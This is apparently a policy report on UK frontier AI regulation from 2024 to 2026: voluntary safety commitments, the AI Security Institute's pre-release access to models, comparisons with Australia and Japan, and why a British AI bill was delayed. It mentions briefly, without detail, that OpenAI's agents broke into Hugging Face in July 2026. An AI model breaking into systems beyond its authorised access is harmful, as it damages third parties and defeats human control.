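The companies chose their own thresholds, and no one had the power to enforce them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft, and did not finish it until August. Still, the commitments had some effect, because several companies published their first safety frameworks in the weeks around the deadline without any law requiring it.

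The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025. Google took about three weeks to publish even a short account of the model's safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that AISI was among the outside testers that had examined the model. It is hard to settle whether the delay broke the commitments, because they allow companies to withhold some information and nobody has been appointed under them to judge compliance.

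The Seoul text was also weaker on access for AISI than ministers sometimes implied. It asked companies to consider, "as appropriate", the results of tests by independent evaluators and by their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States. Britain's claim to early access came instead from pledges companies made at the 2023 Bletchley summit, which the UK government described as a promise of "priority access", and from separate agreements with individual developers.

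### AISI's access to models before release

The pledges took time to produce results. In April 2024 Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given AISI anything close to pre-release access. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had published results from pre-release tests of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Voluntary testing has been useful to developers as well as to government. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

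In September 2026, Anthropic bypassed this arrangement by releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to AISI. Drawing on the Financial Times, Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had done so. AISI had not lost access to every developer, since it tested OpenAI's Astra in the week that model came out.

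Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

Anthropic's reasons are less certain. According to a Politico report of 24 September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. An unnamed official said the aim was to secure US systems first, adding, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and the White House did not reply, so it is reasonable to infer, but not established, that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request.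 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but Jones and Stan name only Mythos 5.1.

The account of how the episode ended also relies on press reports. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Neither the companies nor the President's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

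The next day Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release. Some of the talks took place at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not mention the White House's reported request to OpenAI and Anthropic, say what either company had agreed to, or announce legislation on access.

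A British right of access would have given Anthropic a legal reason to refuse the White House's request, but Britain might still not have got access to the model. Mythos 5.1 was available only in the United States, so a duty that began when a company released a model in Britain would not have applied. Parliament would have had to base the duty on something else, such as the developer's other business in Britain. In the summer, Washington had issued a binding order under its export control laws covering earlier Anthropic models. If it had done so again instead of making a request, the company would have faced conflicting legal duties and would probably have obeyed the American one.

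Dependence on developers' goodwill may also affect how AISI behaves. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. Because AISI needs developers' permission to examine their new models, it has a reason to be tactful when reporting on earlier ones. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

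The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test open-weight models without permission, but it usually gets them only when everyone else does. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cybersecurity capabilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even perfect cooperation from American developers would therefore give only a few months' warning before similar capabilities became available to anyone.

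### Australia and Japan

The Australian government prepared to move from guidance to law, then decided against it. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models, including testing before release, record-keeping and compliance checks. It asked the public whether to put them into existing laws, a framework Act or a dedicated AI Act. On the same day it published a voluntary standard that closely matched nine of the ten guardrails, so that companies could get ready.

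The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended in August 2025 that ministers pause the mandatory guardrails until they had finished reviewing existing law for gaps. In October the government replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance. Its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relied on existing laws and regulators and did not take the mandatory guardrails forward. The plan also included a A$29.9 million AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. Australia entered 2026 with an arrangement much like Britain's. Companies that had prepared early for the mandatory guardrails had spent money on rules that were not introduced, which may make them slower to prepare next time.

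Japan passed an Act on AI in May 2025, which took full effect that September, but it contains no penalties. The Act makes the government responsible for a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted in December, and sets up a headquarters led by the Prime Minister. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government measures. If AI harms people's rights, officials can investigate and then give the company guidance or advice.

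In an early case, in January 2026, the Japanese government opened an inquiry after users of xAI's Grok generated sexualised images of real people. It asked X, the social network on which Grok runs, to prevent this. X restricted the feature that month, but governments in several other countries, some with the power to impose fines, were also pressing it to do so, so we can learn little from the case about whether cooperation alone would have worked. Japan's approach has given officials a clear mandate to ask questions, which AISI lacks, but no power to compel answers. A government that wanted that power would have to legislate again.

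### Signs that a measure needs an Act

A government that starts with voluntary measures should decide at the start what would count as failure. Otherwise each setback can look temporary, as the British government's language about "retaining" access suggests. The conditions ministers set in 2024 are a sensible start, but they depend heavily on how confident ministers feel. More concrete signs of failure would be easier for Parliament and the public to check.

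Refused or late access is the easiest problem to observe. For every major release, the government could publish whether AISI had the model beforehand, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. A single refusal might reflect a tight schedule or a security concern. Refusal at another government's request is more serious, because Britain cannot fix it by working better with the developer. On this measure, voluntary access clearly failed in September 2026, even though the failure lasted only a few weeks.

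Unreported incidents are harder to count, but how the government first hears of serious incidents is a useful proxy. If it learns of them mainly from victims, journalists or foreign agencies, voluntary reporting is not working. Narayan said in his October statement that ministers were still considering how near misses could be identified and reported, so they do not yet have a reliable way to count them.

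Another sign is that companies begin to weaken their commitments because rivals have weaker ones. OpenAI wrote in its safety framework of April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and one of its founders, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A company in this position may sincerely want a stricter rule if it applies to everyone. An Act, unlike guidance, can impose such a rule, at least on the companies within its reach. The problem also grows with the number of developers, as ministers predicted in 2024. DeepSeek, for instance, is not among the twenty companies that have signed the Seoul commitments.

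By late 2026 the case for legislation was strongest on access and incident reporting, two of the ten gaps that MPs identified in November. Ministers had reason to doubt that every developer would cooperate, and existing powers could not fill either gap. That leaves the last of the 2024 conditions, that binding rules should do more good than harm.

Those who would wait longer reply, reasonably, that an early Act can lock in a bad test. For example, the EU relied on a laboratory test of new cars' emissions that dated largely from the 1980s and 1990s, and manufacturers learned to do well on it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015. The EU began to replace the test only in 2017. Tests of AI models are far less mature. When the UK government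 set up AISI, it said that the available techniques might not justify calling any system safe. If Parliament had required models to pass a particular biology or hacking test in 2024, developers could have trained their models to pass it, and replacing it might have taken another Act.

This is a good argument against writing tests into an Act, and against any rule that officially treats a model as safe once it passes. It is much weaker against giving AISI a right of access to models, because Parliament can require developers to provide this access while leaving AISI to choose and change the tests. It is also weak against mandatory incident reporting, though a legal definition of "incident" can go out of date too. Waiting for better tests before securing access may be self-defeating, since AISI needs the newest models to develop those tests.

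## Getting a bill into the legislative programme

A department that decides a measure needs an Act must compete with other departments for parliamentary time. Most of this competition happens inside government, months before MPs see a bill. The UK Government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a handbook for the civil servants who prepare bills, sets out the steps.

### From policy to bid

Before drafting starts, the Cabinet committee responsible for the subject must agree what the bill will do, and the Treasury must accept its cost. If an AI bill created a regulator at arm's length from ministers, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury would also have to approve the new body. If it put new burdens on technology companies, officials would have to check it against the government's principles for digital regulation. They would also have to consult the ICO about anything that involved personal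 data.

The minister then bids for a slot by writing to the Leader of the House of Commons, who chairs the Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee. This Cabinet committee manages the legislative programme, and it usually receives about twice as many bids as there are slots. It normally considers:

- whether the bill is necessary, or whether regulations or an administrative change would be enough;
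- how important and urgent it is, with manifesto promises and international obligations counting in its favour;
- how far the department has settled the policy;
- whether the department has already published the bill in draft;
- how much opposition it is likely to meet, in Parliament and outside; and
- how it affects Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Length matters because a long bill needs more days of debate. If a proposal is short and uncontroversial, the department should consider giving it to a backbench MP instead.

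A bill that is politically important enough can get a slot before its details are worked out, provided the committee is confident that officials will finish them in time. Ministers can therefore make up for poor preparation with political support, at least at this stage.

The handbook's example timetable starts nine or ten months before a session, when the committee asks for bids and the Cabinet provisionally chooses the bills. The committee reviews the list five or six months before the session, and the Cabinet settles it about a month before the King's Speech. A late bid needs a very strong case, since it may displace another bill.

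A team of three to five civil servants manages most bills. Drafting begins when a bill has a slot and an agreed policy. The department's lawyers send written instructions to Parliamentary Counsel, who reply with draft clauses, and the two sides revise the text until they agree. The committee must then approve the final text, an assessment of the costs and a memorandum justifying each delegated power. If the bill is not ready, the committee can postpone or drop it.

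Ministers should not promise a bill for the next session until the committee has agreed to include it. Before then, they should say at most that they will legislate "when parliamentary time allows", and only if their colleagues have already agreed the policy. The 2023 white paper used this phrase about its proposed duty on regulators. A company that reads it can infer that ministers have agreed on a policy, but not that they have a date in mind.

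### How much time there is

The Commons sits on about 150 days a year. In a session of the usual length, about a year, its rules set aside 20 days for the opposition parties, at least 27 days in the main chamber for backbench debates, and 13 Fridays for private members' bills, which come from members who are not ministers. The government controls most of the remaining 90 days or so, but it also needs them for the Budget, the debate on the King's Speech and other business. According to the UK Government handbook, no more than a third of time in the chamber tends to be available for government bills, which works out at about 50 days a year.

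Parliament typically passes between 30 and 60 public Acts a year, including routine finance Acts and private members' bills.

Each bill also has to wait between stages. By convention, two weekends pass between a bill's publication and its second reading in the Commons. Committee stage can usually start a week later, and report stage a week after committee ends. In the Lords, two weekends pass before second reading, then 14 days before committee, and another 14 days before report for long and complex bills. These gaps alone add up to about nine weeks.

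In practice, bills on technology take much longer. The table shows nine that became law between 2021 and 2025.

| Act | Introduced | Royal Assent | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | November 2020 | April 2021 | 6 |
| Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 | November 2023 | April 2024 | 6 |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 | 6 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | October 2024 | June 2025 | 8 |
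| Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 | September 2024 | July 2025 | 11 |
| Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | November 2020 | November 2021 | 12 |
| Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | November 2021 | December 2022 | 12 |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | April 2023 | May 2024 | 13 |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | March 2022 | October 2023 | 19 |

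The median for the Acts in the table is about ten and a half months. The median for all government bills would probably be shorter, because finance bills and emergency bills pass quickly, but an AI bill would have more in common with these Acts. After Royal Assent, companies normally get at least two more months before any substantive duty takes effect.

### The programme of May 2026

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 shows how crowded a legislative programme can be. The official briefing notes, *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), list 37 bills. *Westminster Watch* (DLA Piper, 2026) puts the number at 35, and *Six takeaways from the King's Speech* (Carter, 2026) puts it at "over 35".

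The next day the Leader of the House, Sir Alan Campbell (2026), published a list that also totals 37 bills: 26 to introduce, eight to carry over from the previous session, and three to publish only in draft. Apart from finance bills, 34 bills could therefore become law during the session. If the session lasts a year, they will get an average of about a day and a half each in the Commons chamber. A substantial bill normally needs two days, one for second reading and one for report and third reading, so there is little spare time, even though the bills carried over had already completed some stages.

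The 2026 King's Speech set out an unusually large programme for a second session. The Institute for Government's *Ten things we learned from the King’s Speech 2026* (2026) found only three larger programmes in recent history: 50 bills in 2005, 40 in 2024 and 38 in 2022. The 2024 session lasted 21 months, and several bills were still unfinished at the end.

None of the 37 bills was an AI bill. Some had deadlines that an AI bill lacked. *What is Before Parliament?* (Ghazi, 2026) explains that the Armed Forces Act 2006 would expire at the end of 2026 without the Armed Forces Bill. Ministers also wanted to pass their health service bill by March 2027 so that they could merge NHS England, which runs the service, into the health department at the start of the financial year.

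Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer and inherited the programme. Ghazi found that by 17 September Parliament had passed four Acts in the new session and had 172 bills before it, 17 of them government bills. Governments can introduce bills that were not in the King's Speech, as the Institute for Government points out, so Burnham could add an AI bill mid-session if he were willing to delay something else.

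Otherwise an AI bill would have to wait for the next session, which would begin around May 2027 if this one runs for a year. On the handbook's example timetable, departments would have bid for that session in July or August 2026, while the government was changing hands, and the committee would review the list in November or December. A bill introduced in May 2027 that moved at the median pace would receive Royal Assent around the end of March 2028. Its first duties would take effect that summer at the earliest, or later if they depended on regulations.

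### Why the Lords can be slower

A government with a large majority can usually control how long the Commons spends on a bill. After second reading, MPs vote on a programme motion, which sets a timetable for the remaining stages, and debate ends when the time runs out even if MPs have not reached every amendment. The Lords has no programme motions, so peers can debate every amendment they table, and the government's whips have to negotiate with the other parties over how many days a bill will take.

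No party has a majority in the Lords, so ministers often lose votes there and then need Commons time to reverse the defeats. In May and June 2025, peers voted repeatedly to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI developers disclose the copyright works used to train their models. MPs rejected the change each time. The bill was mainly about other uses of data, but the dispute delayed it by about a month. An AI bill would give peers many more opportunities for such amendments.

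By convention, the Lords does not vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto promise, although it can amend it. The Commons can override the Lords under the Parliament Acts, but only if the bill started in the Commons and MPs pass it again in the next session, at least a year after its original second reading there. Because of this delay, a minister who wants duties in force soon will usually prefer to compromise with the Lords.

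Whips also have to spread the work between the two Houses. If most bills start in the Commons, they reach the Lords together in the second half of the session, when time is short. Starting an AI bill in the Lords would avoid that queue, but the government could not then use the Parliament Acts.

### Carry-over and draft bills

A government bill that has not passed by the end of a session normally lapses, and ministers have to start again. To avoid this, a minister can ask the Commons to carry a bill over, provided it is still in the House where it began. The bill then resumes in the next session at the stage it had reached. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was carried over at the end of the last session.

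Carry-over saves the work already done on a bill but uses up time in the next session. Bills left over from the previous programme made up more than a fifth of the May 2026 programme. Carry-over also makes a missed deadline less serious for ministers, who may then let progress on a difficult bill slow. A carried-over bill that began in the Commons lapses 12 months after its first reading there if it has not finished its Commons stages, unless MPs agree to an extension.

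Publishing a bill in draft takes more time and work at the start. The department has to produce nearly all the documents that a full bill requires, and a parliamentary committee then takes evidence on the draft, usually for several months, in a process called pre-legislative scrutiny. This lets ministers correct mistakes before they publicly commit to the text. The committee that manages the programme looks favourably on bills that have been through this scrutiny, though it does not guarantee them a slot. The Commons may also skip the evidence hearings it would otherwise hold at committee stage.

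The Online Safety Act shows that early scrutiny does not always help a bill pass quickly. The government published a draft in May 2021, a joint committee of MPs and peers reported on it that December, and ministers introduced the bill in March 2022. Parliament then took 19 months to pass it. In July 2022 the Commons broke off the bill's report stage as the Conservatives began choosing a new leader. MPs did not return to it until December, by which time the prime minister had changed twice.

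A draft bill on frontier AI would let developers, AISI and outside researchers test its definitions against real models and incidents before they became law. But if the department published the draft in one session and the bill in the next, the first duties could start a year later than without a draft. That delay would be easier to justify for a licensing system than for a short clause on access to models.

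### Private members' bills on AI

Backbench MPs and peers can introduce private members' bills, which do not need a slot in the government's programme, but few become law. Early in each session, 20 MPs win a ballot that gives their bills priority on the 13 Fridays set aside for private members' bills. Other bills wait behind theirs, and if time runs out before MPs have debated a bill, a single objection stops it that day. A bill that would require new public spending also needs a money resolution, which only a minister can propose. Most private members' bills that succeed therefore have government support, and some are small government bills that a department has handed to a backbencher.

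Lord Holmes of Richmond has twice introduced a bill that would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and put principles like those in the 2023 white paper into law. "It is time to legislate and to lead," he told peers (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but Parliament dissolved for the general election before MPs could debate it. He introduced it again in March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows only a first reading before the session ended in April 2026, and a private member's bill cannot carry over to the next session.

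On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He used the Ten Minute Rule, under which a backbencher makes a short speech in favour of a new law. The campaign group ControlAI had already drafted the text with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel therefore did not need the government's drafters, but he still needed time in the chamber.

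More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to back the bill. The government declined. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the second reading was due on 13 November, but MPs do not appear to have debated the bill that day. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described the Plaid Cymru MP's forthcoming debate as the first in the Commons on the subject.

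A bill like Sobel's can still be useful for putting pressure on the government. Sobel argued that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". On the day he introduced it, ministers said they were exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). There is no public evidence that the bill prompted this, and the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident in July had already increased the pressure.

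### Emergency Acts

Ministers can also get an urgent bill passed outside the programme, sometimes in a single day. In April 2025 the Chinese owner of British Steel was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which would have been very difficult to restart. The government recalled Parliament from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April. By that evening, the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 had passed both Houses and received Royal Assent. The Act let ministers order the company to keep the furnaces running and made it a crime to disobey.

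The bill could pass this quickly because everyone could see the deadline, the opposition parties did not try to block it, and ministers wanted a short list of powers over a single industry in England. The Act was only a temporary answer. Thirteen months later, the government put a second steel bill in the King's Speech to allow it to nationalise the company.

Acts passed quickly also contain more mistakes, because fewer people have time to find them. In July 2014 Parliament took four days to pass an Act that let ministers require telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications. A year later, in a case brought by two MPs, the High Court ruled that part of it was incompatible with EU law. The Act expired at the end of 2016 and a much longer one replaced it.

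An emergency Act could work for AI if the aim were narrow, such as making a company withdraw one dangerous model from the British market. It would be a poor way to create a system of access rights, incident reports and appeals, because companies and regulators would need time to examine the definitions.

Ministers could draft a short AI bill before they need it. The Coronavirus Act 2020 drew on a bill that officials had written years earlier in case of a flu pandemic. An AI draft could go unused and do little harm, and ministers could publish it so that MPs and developers could point out problems while there was still time to fix them.

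### Is time really the obstacle?

Ministers who postpone a bill usually blame a shortage of parliamentary time. This is sometimes true, since a programme of 34 bills with about 50 days in the chamber has little slack, and the Lords is harder still to speed up. But the government largely decides how to use its time in the Commons. Meg Russell and Daniel Gover's *Taking Back Control* (2021) argues that ministers have too much power over what MPs debate and when. If it is right about the extent of that power, a bill lacks time mostly because ministers chose to put other business ahead of it.

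There is evidence for this view. In 2023, the year of the white paper, the Commons finished early so often that Labour accused the Conservatives of running a "zombie" parliament. A bill creating the duty on regulators would have been short, and it is hard to believe there was no room for it that year. In 2026 the Institute for Government thought Starmer had tried to find space for almost every department, which suggests that internal politics as well as urgency influenced the list. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written from inside the Labour party, said the government had still not introduced its promised AI bill because of "competing priorities".

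A department that does not expect a slot has little reason to assign lawyers and officials to a bill. The bill is therefore not ready when the next bidding round begins, which gives the committee a good reason to reject it. A prime minister can break this cycle by asking for the bill, because the committee can give an important bill a slot before its policy is complete. Without that support, longer parliamentary sessions would probably only make room for other departments' bills.

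Outsiders cannot easily tell which problem is holding up a particular bill, because the government does not publish bids. Ministers' wording offers a clue. They can promise to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" only after their colleagues have agreed the policy, so a bill promised in those words may be waiting for a slot. When ministers say they are still "exploring" action, as they did about superintelligence in September, they have probably not agreed what a bill should contain, and more parliamentary time would not help.

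## Britain's frontier AI bill, 2024 to 2026

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Joe Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, compares this pledge with the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the government undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers. The programme contained no AI bill, although TechRadar's *New UK Government unveils bills for AI, Cybersecurity and Resilience* reported that it did. It did include the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced 16 months later.

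### The short bill

The Guardian later reported that ministers had meant to publish, within months of taking office, a short bill requiring companies to hand over their most powerful models to AISI for testing. Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that legislation would come within a year. He said it would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

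Kyle was speaking in the week of Donald Trump's election. Ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas, but in February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that it would not reach Parliament before the summer. Ministers wanted to align with the new American administration and were afraid of putting off AI companies. One source said there were still no firm proposals, but another said officials had prepared a version months earlier, which Trump's return had left in doubt.

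Two weeks before that report, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration on AI that about 60 countries supported at a Paris summit. The British government said it had concerns about global governance and national security. When an MP asked Kyle to elaborate, he listed other agreements that Britain had signed in Paris, including one on cyber security with France, and said that the government would always put the national interest first (Hansard, 2025). The refusal is weak evidence that Britain wanted to please Washington, since two governments can reject the same text for different reasons.

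### Copyright and the wider bill

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle had dropped the short bill in favour of a "comprehensive" one that would cover copyright as well as safety. The new bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, a delay of at least a year.

The copyright dispute had begun separately in December 2024, when ministers proposed letting developers train models on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers objected, and peers took up their cause in the long argument over the Data (Use and Access) Bill. A government source told the Guardian that ministers thought they could use the AI bill to find a solution. The promise of a later bill probably also helped ministers argue that peers should stop amending the data bill.

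Copyright soon took up much of the discussion of AI legislation. When MPs questioned ministers about their legislative proposals on AI on 25 June 2025, part of the answer was about getting AI companies to license and pay for more creative work, according to the UK Parliament record. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, tried to bring the exchange back to safety, citing Trump's proposal to stop American states regulating AI for ten years as a reason for Britain to take the lead. Earlier that month three committee chairs had written to Kyle about a parliamentary working group on AI. They included the chair of the Liaison Committee, which is made up of Commons committee chairs and questions the prime minister (Liaison Committee, *Joint letter to DSIT re AI Bill*, 2025).

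The wider bill now needed a copyright policy, and the government could not settle on one. About 11,500 people and organisations had responded to its consultation. Of those who used the online form, 88% said developers should need a licence in every case, and 3% supported the opt-out that ministers preferred. In March 2026, eight weeks before the King's Speech, the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option.

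In September 2025, three months after the decision to widen the bill, Keir Starmer made Kyle business secretary and put Liz Kendall in charge of the technology department.

### A King's Speech without an AI bill

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill. According to Jones, the government spread digital policy across many bills, including ones touching on cyber security, health data, digital identity and facial recognition. Three weeks later Lord Holmes of Richmond, whose own AI bill had failed twice, complained to the Lords of a "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Parallel Parliament). On 16 July another peer pointed out that relying on existing regulators would be difficult in practice because the cyber bill was about to give them much more to do. The peer asked whether the government planned any further additions (UK Parliament).

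Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the bill. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that peers used an urgent question to press the new government on its strategy and funding for AI and science. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gained the right to attend Cabinet but now worked across two departments. Chi Onwurah wrote to him from the House of Commons in September, addressing the letter to both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

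The Guardian reported the same month that work on compulsory testing before release, the central proposal of the 2024 bill, had lapsed. So the proposal was not moving forward even as a policy two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### The argument in autumn 2026

Narayan gave different answers to different audiences. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article in The Times. Ministers normally seek agreement to a new policy by writing to their colleagues, so his denial fits the Guardian's account of a stalled policy, although it covers only one week.

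At the Labour conference shortly afterwards, Narayan said more bluntly that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

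Lawyers whom Breese quotes disputed the second point. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other material, the owners may be able to sue, but that is not a ban on training. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Even if Narayan had been right about the law, a ban on training in Britain would not give AISI access to a model trained in California.

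Some of the government's critics backed a ban on superintelligence, while the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a law covering the whole economy and Byrne's committee wanted powers over frontier developers. Ministers could reject the ban without answering the case for a short bill on testing, and Narayan did roughly that in his remark about superintelligence. In his statement to Parliament on 12 October, he accepted part of the case for such a bill, writing that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. He announced better cyber defences for government and a specialist team to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, and said ministers would consider how the cyber bill could better protect essential services.

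### Burnham's statement of 30 November

Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee as prime minister on 30 November, three days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which he said the attackers had used AI tools. Byrne, Onwurah and Alex Sobel, the MP behind the superintelligence bill, were on the panel.

In the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he quoted a warning from AISI that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He then said that "humans have to remain in control of this technology" and set out four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and might work inside the companies to do so. Finally, AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands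 of "bad actors".

Burnham presented these as the start of an international conversation. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) called the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact" and promised that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. It also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models and cyber defence.

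When asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He accepted that the cyber bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, and that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the Manchester summit in November 2027. He gave no timetable for a British Act. That evening Downing Street published his two-page follow-up, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). Ten days earlier, the government had replied to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, six days late, stressing the role of existing regulators.

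A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, and that no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

### International principles before a British Act

There is a reasonable case for this order. Most of the companies that Britain wants to regulate are American, and they would find one set of rules easier to follow than twenty. They also have some power to keep their products out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the European Union, citing the unpredictability of regulation there. Britain is a smaller market, so Reynolds's worry has some basis. Burnham may also find developers more willing to accept regulation than before. In the fuller extract published in *Today's AI debate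 with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister said that some people in the leading companies had told the government that "intervention is needed".

Britain lost access to new models in September 2026 even though it had passed no law, so going without an Act does not guarantee access. A G20 compact would be a political statement, so Burnham's second and third principles, on incident reporting and independent checks, would still need an Act to bind companies in Britain. G20 members adopt agreements by consensus, so the compact's text will probably be no stronger than the United States and China will both accept.

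This order would also take a long time. If ministers wait for the Manchester summit in November 2027 and put a bill in the next King's Speech, perhaps in May 2028, a bill that moves at the median pace for technology Acts would receive Royal Assent around the end of March 2029. Its first duties might take effect that June, nearly five years after the 2024 King's Speech. Parliament must dissolve by July 2029, so an early election or a slow committee stage could prevent the bill from passing. Ministers could save about six months by introducing it straight after the summit. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggests that Burnham's timeline could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. But for now, Burnham's answer makes a bill in the 2027 session less likely, because it came in the weeks when the Cabinet committee on legislation would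 normally review the list for that session.

Britain could legislate while it negotiates, as it has with tax. In 2020 Parliament introduced a 2% tax on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, most of them American, while ministers were still negotiating an international agreement on taxing such companies. Ministers promised to repeal the tax once a global solution was in place. The United States announced retaliatory tariffs in 2021 but suspended them while talks continued. The agreement then stalled, and in 2025 Britain was still collecting the tax. The example supports legislating first, since Britain would otherwise have had neither the agreement nor the money. It also shows that the United States may retaliate, which it could do more directly than through tariffs by asking developers to withhold their models.

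### What delayed the bill

A shortage of parliamentary time explains little of the delay before May 2026. Ministers introduced two other technology bills in the autumn of 2024, and the session was unusually long. In June 2025 Kyle also replaced a short bill with a long one, which a department worried about time would have been unlikely to do. Lack of time better explains the delay in May 2026, when the programme was crowded, but by then there was no agreed AI policy to put in a bill.

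The explanation that the bill was not ready has more support. The wording of the 2024 King's Speech suggests that ministers had not agreed what the bill would do, and one of the Guardian's sources said much the same seven months later. The claim that officials had already prepared a version does not necessarily contradict this, because lawyers can draft a clause on testing before ministers decide which companies it covers or what happens if one refuses. Still, the core of the bill was simple, and the government already had an institute that could do the testing. If the prime minister had made a firm decision, officials could probably have finished the bill in 2025.

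The government's wish to stay close to Washington best explains the first missed deadline. Kyle was still promising legislation in the week Trump won, and within four months the bill had been delayed. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources, but they were describing their own party's plans, and Reynolds made a related argument openly in December 2026. Foreign policy explains the June 2025 decision less well. A comprehensive bill with copyright rules would have annoyed American technology companies more than a short bill on testing, so a government trying to please them had little reason to prefer it, unless it wanted the delay.

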